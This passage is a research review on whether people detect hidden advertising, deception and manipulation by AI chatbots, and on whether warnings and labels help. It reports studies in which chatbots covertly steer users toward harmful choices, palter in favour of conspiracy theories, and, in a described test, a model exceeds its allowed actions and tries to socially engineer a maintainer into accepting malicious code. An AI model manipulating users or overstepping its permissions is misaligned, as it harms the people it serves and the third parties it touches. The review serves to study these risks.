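These explanations are the closest either study comes to showing the belief that AI has no motives, specifically the idea that nobody is steering the model. The participants saw the brand names but assumed the model had simply picked them up in training. That is often a good guess, because popular brands appear constantly in the text that models learn from. A single mention of LinkedIn is therefore almost no evidence that anyone paid for it, and even a suspicious user would have trouble telling from one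 conversation whether someone had.

Some experienced users recognized the advertising at once because the chatbots they knew didn't behave that way. Almost all the participants had used ChatGPT, but that comparison would help less if advertising inside answers became common. One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise. It said no, and the participant later complained that it had misled them with something "technically true".

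In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) suggest that users be more suspicious of new or little-known brands, since a model is likely to mention famous ones anyway. This advice might help with an obscure supplement, but it would not have helped users notice the LinkedIn and Nike promotions in their experiment.

### How people rated the answers

The ads lowered the chatbot's performance on many standard tests by a few percent. Yet participants who got hidden ads from GPT-4o rated their chatbot higher for helpfulness, credibility and relevance than any other group did. They were also about 19% more likely than the other groups to think well of the products it mentioned.

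Tang and Shin describe this as a preference for answers with ads. But each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody chose between answers with and without ads. With about 30 people in each group, some of the difference in ratings may be luck. The safer conclusion is that hidden advertising didn't noticeably damage the chatbot's reputation, at least when a capable model worked the ads in smoothly. GPT-3.5 was clumsier. One participant called it "more of a salesperson", and people had a lower opinion of the products it promoted.

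Tang and colleagues found that people who used GPT-4o with the "Sponsored" link rated it lower on every measure than people who got the same kind of ads without the link. Yet only 51.7% of the people with the link noticed it, and no more than four clicked on it. Many more complained to the chatbot or asked it to leave the products out. Salvi and colleagues found that labels had little effect on what people chose in the bookshop, but Tang and colleagues mostly measured opinions. A label may lower people's trust in a chatbot without changing what they do.

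Participants mostly began to view the ads negatively after the questionnaire turned to products and advertising. Until then, many had rated the chatbot as helpful and credible. The chatbot's answers hadn't changed, but the questions gave people a reason to think of them as sales talk. Participants already had persuasion knowledge but apparently hadn't thought to apply it to a chatbot that was helping them write a letter.

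About a third of participants said they could tell if a chatbot was following instructions to advertise, and about a third said they could not. The rest said it would depend, for example on whether they had asked for a recommendation or whether the product seemed out of place. A product that suits the conversation is the hardest to recognize as advertising, and systems like this one are designed to pick such products.

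### Ads in chatbots in late 2026

ChatGPT's ads differ from those in these experiments. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labeled ads appear below an answer or beside an image while ChatGPT is creating it. A separate system selects them, and the model that writes the answers has no access to them unless the user chooses to share one. OpenAI calls this principle "answer independence". Only people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, see ads, and OpenAI excludes accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. It also keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics.

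The program has grown quickly since February. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though many of them never see an ad because of their plan, age or country. The ads have also become more prominent. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced the format that appears during image generation, and Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that the standard ad became wider at the end of October.

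Although the ads stay out of the answers, the conversation determines which ads people see. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and helps run an auction among advertisers. If users allow personalization, the system can also use their past chats. Advertisers don't see the conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

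Tang and Shin note that Microsoft began running ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, in 2023. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A user could check the chatbot's answers for ads, find none, and still be giving Meta information it uses to sell ads elsewhere.

The 61% figure from the bookshop therefore doesn't predict how ads affect ChatGPT users. They have to notice a labeled box below the answer, which should be much easier than noticing a slant in the answer itself. How easy it is depends on the design. When OpenAI announced the ads, the blog Pixel Envy called them "barely-distinguished" from the answers in *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*. About half of the participants in *Ads that Talk Back* overlooked a label, although that label was just a small link. An ad that closely matches the conversation might also look like part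 of the advice. OpenAI states that an ad is not an endorsement, but neither experiment tested whether users make that distinction when an ad sits directly below an answer they trust.

The bookshop is a closer model for the shopping assistants that retailers run, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky. A retailer can write the assistant's instructions and earn money from what the assistant sells. Salvi and colleagues didn't test these products, so their results aren't evidence that either one steers customers. But the results show that a retailer could redirect many purchases with a few paragraphs of instructions, and that most customers would probably not report noticing anything.

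## Whether people notice deception and hidden persuasion

Chatbots that flatter people or promote products mostly do it with true statements. In other experiments, an AI system defended false claims or steered people toward choices that would hurt them. People might notice this more often, because a false claim can conflict with something they already know. Most of these experiments measured how much people's beliefs or choices changed, and few asked whether they had noticed anything.

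### Wrong verdicts with reasons attached

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested whether giving reasons makes a false claim more believable. They showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only the verdict, and the other 300 also read a short explanation.

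GPT-3 wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence. For a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", it described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. The model didn't need to want to mislead people, because the researchers chose which side it argued.

A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. Wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines by even more, and explanations strengthened that effect too.

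Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, possibly because false stories are more novel. Another possible reason is that people often already lean toward the right answer, which leaves a deceptive explanation more room to change their ratings than an honest one. So the result doesn't show that falsehoods would work better than the truth on someone with no opinion.

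Participants who were good at puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong were not clearly better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation.

The closest thing to a measure of beliefs about motives was six questions about trust in the AI's ability, benevolence and integrity. People who trusted the AI more were more easily swayed by wrong verdicts given without explanations, and adding an explanation didn't strengthen this relationship. But people answered the questions after the task, so accepting the verdicts may have led them to trust the AI. The trust score also combines the belief that the AI means well with the belief that it is competent.

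People did resist bad logic. One explanation supported a headline about a news channel's planned expansion by stating that the channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true of a channel with no plans to expand. When a deceptive explanation was illogical in this way, people's belief in the false headline was 0.35 points lower than when the explanation's conclusion followed from its reasons. They were evidently checking the message to some extent, as Sperber and colleagues would expect, but people can do that without wondering what the AI or its operator wants.

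These results measure whether participants believed the AI's verdicts, not whether they detected deception. A participant who rejected a wrong verdict could have thought the AI was mistaken, biased or dishonest, and the ratings would look the same.

The headlines are also better evidence than the other half of the experiment, in which 610 people judged trivia. One of the paper's trivia examples has its labels reversed. The paper treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but black boxes are bright orange.

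### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each of 233 participants considered three imaginary decisions, either about money or about emotional difficulties. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these included choosing a fitness tracker and handling a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

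Participants rated a set of options, talked with an AI assistant, and rated the options again. One assistant tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| Decisions | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Found the assistant helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
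| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The effect is large by any of the figures below, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two rows. A later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the shift in that version is up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

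Sabour and colleagues infer from the helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. This inference is shaky because a customer can find a salesperson helpful and still know the salesperson wants a sale. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the assistant had an ulterior motive. The last column counts only people who mentioned such a motive unprompted, so more may have suspected one.

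Nobody who discussed a purchase with the neutral assistant mentioned a hidden motive, so the remarks about the other two assistants weren't just general complaints about AI. For emotional decisions, the differences in suspicion were small enough to be due to chance.

Many people must still have followed bad advice without voicing any suspicion. Even if everyone who suspected the assistant that had only a hidden aim had followed its advice on all three purchases, it would still have had to sway at least another 13 to 20 of every 100 decisions, depending on which of the paper's figures is right.

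The psychological tactics may have made people more likely to notice the assistant's hidden motive. In financial decisions, the share of people who mentioned one rose from 13.2% to 28.9%, but the groups were small, so this is a difference between roughly 5 people and 11. The tactics didn't make the assistant more effective at changing decisions, and the extra suspicion didn't clearly make it less effective.

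Fact-checking the assistant with tactics would not have helped much, because it made up information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. It appealed to pleasure or diverted people's attention much more often.

People made more harmful switches in financial decisions than in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust AI too much on financial questions because they see it as objective, which would be an example of the machine heuristic. But their study didn't measure perceived objectivity, and bad advice about a purchase would be harder to recognize anyway, because people know less about four unfamiliar fitness trackers than about their own friendships. Participants who trusted AI more made slightly more harmful financial choices, but that relationship could be due to chance.

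### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 and had them discuss the theory with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which they had instructed to argue for or against it.

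| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

Unless the model was instructed to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading a theory as at refuting one. Everyone started near the middle, so misleading arguments had no more room to shift beliefs than accurate ones did. This supports the less surprising explanation of Danry and colleagues' result, that misleading arguments shifted beliefs more in their study because they had more room to do so.

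People trusted AI more after talking to the misleading chatbot. In the first experiment, their agreement that they generally trusted technologies like ChatGPT rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among those whose chatbot had argued against the theory. People also rated the misleading chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed friendlier because it supported an idea people already half believed. If so, the effect came partly from agreement, as it does with flattery.

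Participants rated the two chatbots about equally biased, near the middle of the scale. Equal ratings were fair, because both chatbots had instructions to argue one side. The chatbots differed in the accuracy of their arguments, which the question about bias didn't cover, so the ratings don't show that participants failed to notice deception.

The middling ratings also suggest that a chatbot can mislead people who don't think it is especially impartial. And how much people trusted AI beforehand didn't consistently predict how the conversations affected them. Both results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which people are misled mainly because they think the chatbot is neutral. But Costello and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve, and people can doubt that a chatbot is neutral without suspecting that someone told it to mislead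 them.

Much of what the misleading chatbot said was true. Costello and colleagues had another AI system score the claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. With safeguards removed, claims for a conspiracy theory averaged 70 and claims against one averaged 79. When the model was told to be accurate, the averages were 90 and 91, but its arguments for the theories still raised belief in them slightly. They call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

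Instructing the model to be accurate still cut the effect by more than half. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory. Often it started out defending the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. This protection came from the model's instructions and didn't require users to be more vigilant.

Correction undid the effect of the misleading conversations, at least for a few minutes. Participants read that the AI may have given them false information, then talked with another chatbot that corrected the AI's specific claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points, ending almost 6 points below its level before the misleading conversations.

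The explanation in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues had a much weaker effect, and most people who had kept a promoted book still kept it. One possible reason is that it revealed the sponsorship but gave no argument against the book, while the correcting chatbot used by Costello and colleagues both revealed the deception and answered the claims. Their experiment therefore can't show how much people gained from learning about the deception alone. Their participants also knew by then which answer the researchers considered correct, and changing a rating is easier than giving up a book.

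### When people know the chatbot wants to persuade them

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports a test of whether knowing a chatbot's aim makes it less persuasive. The chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, and the researchers told some participants that it would try to persuade them. Those participants' belief in the theories fell by 9.1 points, about 2 points less than with the ordinary version. That difference could easily be chance, but given the margin of error, the warning could also have reduced the effect by up to 6 points, which is more than half.

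The chatbot was much less persuasive when researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Shortening its replies by about half made no clear difference.

Participants may have been right to keep listening after they learned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Knowing that someone wants to persuade you is a reason to examine their arguments, and arguments based on facts can hold up under examination. The experiment shows that knowing a persuader's aim doesn't always make people reject a good argument, but it doesn't show whether this knowledge would help them reject a bad one.

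### How people resisted a debunking chatbot

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, examined what people said when they resisted attempts by a chatbot, DebunkBot, to talk them out of conspiracy theories. The transcripts came from a 2024 study by Costello and others.

Some participants doubted the chatbot's judgment. One told it that it couldn't see nuance and took anything in writing as the truth, and another told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism because it attributes a human failing, gullibility, to the machine. Calling the chatbot gullible is almost the opposite of accusing it of having an agenda, since a gullible adviser is sincere but has been fooled.

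Another participant was "not as quick to trust official government sources" that the chatbot relied on. The motive here is the government's, and the chatbot only repeats its sources. A few people went further and argued that chatbots are "programmed by liberals", which is a claim about who is steering the model, not about the model's own intentions.

So people questioned motives as well as facts, though the motives in these remarks were those of the people and institutions behind the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues offer the remarks as illustrations and give no counts, so it isn't clear which objection was most common. They also point out that experiments on AI persuasion rarely measure beforehand what people think about the system, including whether they think it has intentions.

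The people who suspected an agenda were partly right, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to "very effectively persuade users" to abandon their conspiracy theory. But the suspicion probably kept some people from accepting good evidence against it, much as Ben in the earlier example flagged sound answers.

### Giving up on the argument

Thinking that a chatbot has no real opinions may make people easier to persuade without making them trust it more. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to move each person toward the opposite of their initial position. People who thought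 they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said this was because AI can't genuinely hold an opinion, or because its position is hard-coded. They saw little point in trying to change its mind, and Tomaino argues that this left them more open to its side of the argument.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a belief about what AI is can increase its influence. People argued back less, and arguing back is one way to check a message. But the reason wasn't that they thought the AI had nothing to gain. Someone who thinks the AI's position is hard-coded may even believe that a programmer chose it on purpose, which would mean that someone is steering the AI.

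The result also differs from Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery worked about equally well whether people thought it came from an AI or a person. Both findings could hold if the belief affects whether people argue back, because people have little to argue with when an adviser takes their side. The belief would then matter more when a chatbot disagrees with someone than when it flatters them.

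People who stop arguing aren't always persuaded, though. One participant whom DebunkBot failed to persuade wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Exercise times are also a low-stakes topic, and people may be more stubborn about views they care about.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hidden persuasion can also have very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the same one and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

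The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This doesn't show that hiding an argument weakens it, because the covert and open conversations probably also differed in how much the chatbot argued. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to persuasion. A fairer test of secrecy would give both groups the same arguments and tell only one group about the purpose.

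The contrast with the hidden-aim experiment probably has a similar explanation. Sabour and colleagues' participants asked the assistant about a decision they had to make, so it could steer them throughout the conversation. They had also only just read about the options, whereas many people have held their views on economic policy for years. Shoppers who ask a chatbot what to buy are more like those participants, so the small political effect is little reassurance about commercial steering.

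Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a user who rarely talks about politics. But even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a chatbot moved a large share of voters in the same direction. In this experiment the chatbot argued against each person's view, so the shifts would partly have canceled out across the electorate.

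### Harm without any wish to deceive

An AI system can also cause harm without trying to mislead anybody. Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills and tells the agent that the test is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The agent sees signs that its target is real, disregards them and breaks into another organization's computer system without trying to hide what it is doing.

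A supervisor who looked only for bad motives could easily miss this. The agent isn't flattering anyone, and no advertiser has paid to influence it. It may have a motive in the broad sense, since it consistently favors completing the exercise, but the testers want that too, so there is no apparent conflict of interest. Checking the agent's competence wouldn't raise an alarm either, because it is skilled enough to get into the system.

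It would be more useful for a supervisor to ask whether the target is real, who owns it and whether the owner has agreed to the test. These questions don't require a theory of what the agent wants. Because the agent isn't hiding what it does, somebody who reads the record of its actions in time could find some of the answers there.

The belief that AI has no motives might still do harm in such a case. Someone who thinks software only carries out instructions might assume the agent will stay within the exercise. A supervisor who thought the agent was determined to finish would have more reason to limit what it can access.

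The experiments on headlines, purchases and conspiracy theories are a poor guide to how well supervisors would notice misbehavior, because participants were deciding whether to accept what an AI told them. Someone supervising an agent has to judge what it does, perhaps over hundreds of steps, and may be responsible for harm to people who never see the conversation.

An ordinary aim can also lead to manipulation. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond what it was allowed to do in order to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, a form of social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The maintainer had good reason to ask what a contributor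 wanted and why. The model's supervisors already knew its aim because they had set the challenge, so they needed to watch how the model pursued it.

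## Whether warnings, labels and lessons help

A short on-screen warning might get people to ask what purpose a chatbot's answer serves when they otherwise never would. Such warnings are easy for a company or regulator to add. In recent trials, one roughly halved a chatbot's influence, while others had no measurable effect.

### A warning about motives

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. These participants also read that models make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present only one side of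 an issue. The control group read no warning.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. It argued for denser housing with opponents, against it with supporters, and for a randomly chosen side with people near the middle. The experiment measured persuasion by averaging five answers on a scale from 0 to 100, including a choice between two housing nonprofits for a $100 donation. People who had read the warning were 1.81 points less persuaded than the control group, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.89.

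In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. One group read the same warning. Another group read it and also learned which side the chatbot had instructions to argue. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points and the longer one by 3.50. The first result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053) and the second narrowly meets it (p = 0.046). These results are weak evidence alone, but they agree with the first experiment, which used a different model and different topics.

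Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The 48% is an average of separate percentages for each issue and each style of argument, with more weight on the more precise ones. The warnings very probably worked, but the 48% figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

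The warning that named the side the chatbot would argue had no detectably greater effect than the one that didn't. But by a rough calculation, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 3 points between them, which is nearly as large as the effect of either.

### Which part of the warning worked

The warning covered mistakes, motives and one-sided evidence together, and Orchinik and Rand didn't test them separately. Some participants may have resisted because they now expected mistakes, without thinking about motives.

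Warnings about errors can work even if they don't mention motives. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine they were clinicians and diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The right answer depended on which of two colors covered more of the picture. An AI assistant gave advice that was consistently wrong for certain pictures. People followed the wrong advice less when told that the assistant was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two figures are equivalent. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and biases made people less likely to repeat the assistant's mistakes later, when they worked alone.

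These participants could see the colors themselves, so the warning only had to make them use that ability. Even so, in a third experiment, people who had both the warning and the assistant made more errors than people who had no assistant.

Orchinik and Rand also measured influence, not detection, and every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade. The warning may therefore have made participants more discerning, like Clara in the earlier example, or just more suspicious, like Ben.

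Some participants may also have chosen not to report a change of mind because they had just read that a chatbot may manipulate people. The donation question partly guards against this, but it provided only one of the five answers in one of the two experiments.

Trust in generative AI fell more among people who had read a warning than among those who hadn't, but the difference was only 0.83 points on a 100-point scale and could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand interpret this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But a person can trust AI as much as before and still reject a good argument from the chatbot they are using.

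### Older research on forewarning

Psychologists studied warnings about persuasion long before chatbots, and Wood and Quinn published two meta-analyses of that research in 2003. People who knew a persuasive message was coming were generally harder to persuade once they had heard it. But before hearing it, they sometimes shifted toward the persuader's position, especially on subjects that mattered little to them.

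A related technique, inoculation, exposes people to a weak version of a misleading argument along with a rebuttal, to prepare them for the strong version. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that puts the benefit of such methods at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who received the treatment would be more resistant than roughly 64 to 67% of those who didn't. This makes Orchinik and Rand's result less surprising, because people seem to respond to a warning about a chatbot much as they do to one about a human speaker.

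### Labels that identify AI

Lawmakers have mostly favored the simpler remedy of labeling text that an AI wrote. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires organizations to label such content when they deploy it. Two American bills from 2023 proposed similar rules, but Congress didn't pass them.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this kind of label on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favor of a policy that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100.

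The AI label made almost no difference. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the label than without one, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than 1.7 points. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed an AI was the author, so participants hadn't overlooked it. Older people were less persuaded when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert, but Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference by party, education or experience with AI.

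The word "expert" may have offset some of the doubt that "AI" caused. Another possibility is that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels might matter more for personal or emotional messages, but they didn't test such messages.

The same seems to hold in conversation. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT talked people out of false beliefs. Participants changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to a human expert, while knowing that it was ChatGPT made no difference. People did not need to see ChatGPT as unusually neutral to be persuaded by it.

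### Why the results differ

The remedies differ in what a user learns from them.

| Remedy | What the user learns | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label (Gallegos and colleagues) | A machine wrote the message | None detected; a cut of more than about 18% is unlikely |
| "Sponsored" label with a warning (the bookshop experiment) | Somebody paid to promote certain books | 55% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% without labels; could be chance |
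| Warning about motives (Orchinik and Rand) | The model may be trying to persuade and may leave out one side | Attitude change fell by about 48% |

No experiment has compared all three remedies using the same messages, so every explanation for the differences is tentative. The contrast also depends partly on the unit, because when measured in points, the largest reduction consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' data (1.7) is close to the one Orchinik and Rand found (2.1).

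An "AI-generated" label carries no information about motives. A reader who believes that AI has none might even find the label reassuring. That would explain why the label has little effect, but Gallegos and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought an AI might want.

This can't explain the bookshop result, where the labels identified the promotion but may not have made shoppers doubt the chatbot's descriptions. Orchinik and Rand's warning was about the arguments themselves, so participants had a reason to wonder what the chatbot had left out. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by adding to the "Sponsored" label that the chatbot may undersell the alternatives.

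In the political experiments, the chatbot also usually argued against people's own opinions, so the warning gave them a reason to dismiss arguments they may have wanted to dismiss anyway. A shopper has no opinion to defend about a book they have never heard of. If this is the main explanation, the same warning should work poorly against commercial steering, and even worse against flattery.

A warning must also be believable. In the 2023 experiment with a mental-health chatbot, only 44% of the people who read that it was manipulative believed it. Orchinik and Rand made the milder and true claim that models can have manipulative motives.

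### Warnings about flattery

A trial of labels for sycophantic chatbots fits the idea that people need some wish to resist. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first group's banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second group's added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

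The plain AI banner didn't change anything the researchers measured. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings didn't clearly reduce how strongly people felt they were in the right, or make them more willing to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see an AI without changing its influence, but that difference is less certain than their conclusion suggests. The two warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by nearly as much, 0.08 and 0.09, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The margins of error for the sense of being right extend to about 0.2, so the study can't rule out an effect larger than 0.15, which the researchers had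 chosen in advance as the smallest that would matter. The evidence on repairing the relationship is firmer and rules out a benefit that large from the most severe warning, so overall the warnings helped a little at best.

The researchers offer three explanations, none of which they tested. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the labels didn't change that feeling. People may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that chatbots flatter them. Or a label may make users wrongly think they understand the system and so rely on it more. The first explanation fits earlier research on human flattery, in which Chan and Sengupta (2010) found that compliments affect even people who recognize them as insincere.

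The banners also described what the chatbot might do but not why. They warned users that it might agree too readily, without mentioning that a company could profit from a satisfied customer. It is unknown whether adding this information would help.

Warnings also failed where people had little reason to resist. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favored one side, and the writers' attitudes moved toward it. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most participants who saw the biased suggestions considered the AI reasonable and balanced.

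The suggestions influenced people more than the same content shown as ordinary text, partly because people worked the biased views into their own writing. This may be why the warning failed, since it is harder to discount a sentence you have accepted as your own than an argument made by a chatbot.

### When disclosure backfires

Research on human advisers shows that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they expected people to discount their advice or felt that people had fair warning. People did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

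Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Turning it down would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt.

That pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, although some users may not want to seem rude to one. The exaggeration could carry over more directly. A company that must display a "Sponsored" label can instruct its chatbot to sell harder to compensate, though researchers haven't tested whether companies do this.

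### Marking each tactic as it appears

The largest reduction came from a tool that points out manipulation during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who wanted help with money toward risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click to see the phrase, how it might affect them and which hidden aim it might serve.

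People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim without the tool and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The experiment tested the notice, tags and explanations only as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Knowing about the hidden aim seems to have led people to question the chatbot's advice more than its motives. Users of the tool disputed what the chatbot had written in 28% of their messages, for example by questioning its logic or asking for sources, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. This fits the proposed chain, in which suspicion of a motive leads people to check the content. But the researchers didn't classify the messages of people without the tool, so it isn't clear how much of the disputing was due to the tags.

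The tool isn't ready for ordinary use. It identified the chatbot's tactics by reading the chatbot's plan, which customers of a booking site can't do. The researchers also tried having a language model identify tactics from the text alone, but its judgments hardly matched those of two human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other. A tool that relied on the text alone would sometimes flag honest advice, and the experiment didn't include an honest chatbot, so it couldn't measure the harm from these false alarms.

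### Lessons in how AI works

In one small trial, a lesson about AI mostly made students more suspicious. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight math puzzles along with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. About half the students had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, while the others had read only a general introduction.

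| Group | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Lesson on how ChatGPT works and fails | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The drop in accepted wrong answers could be due to chance, but the rise in rejected correct ones was statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the students who had the lesson were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is only weak evidence because there were so few students. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier trial by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

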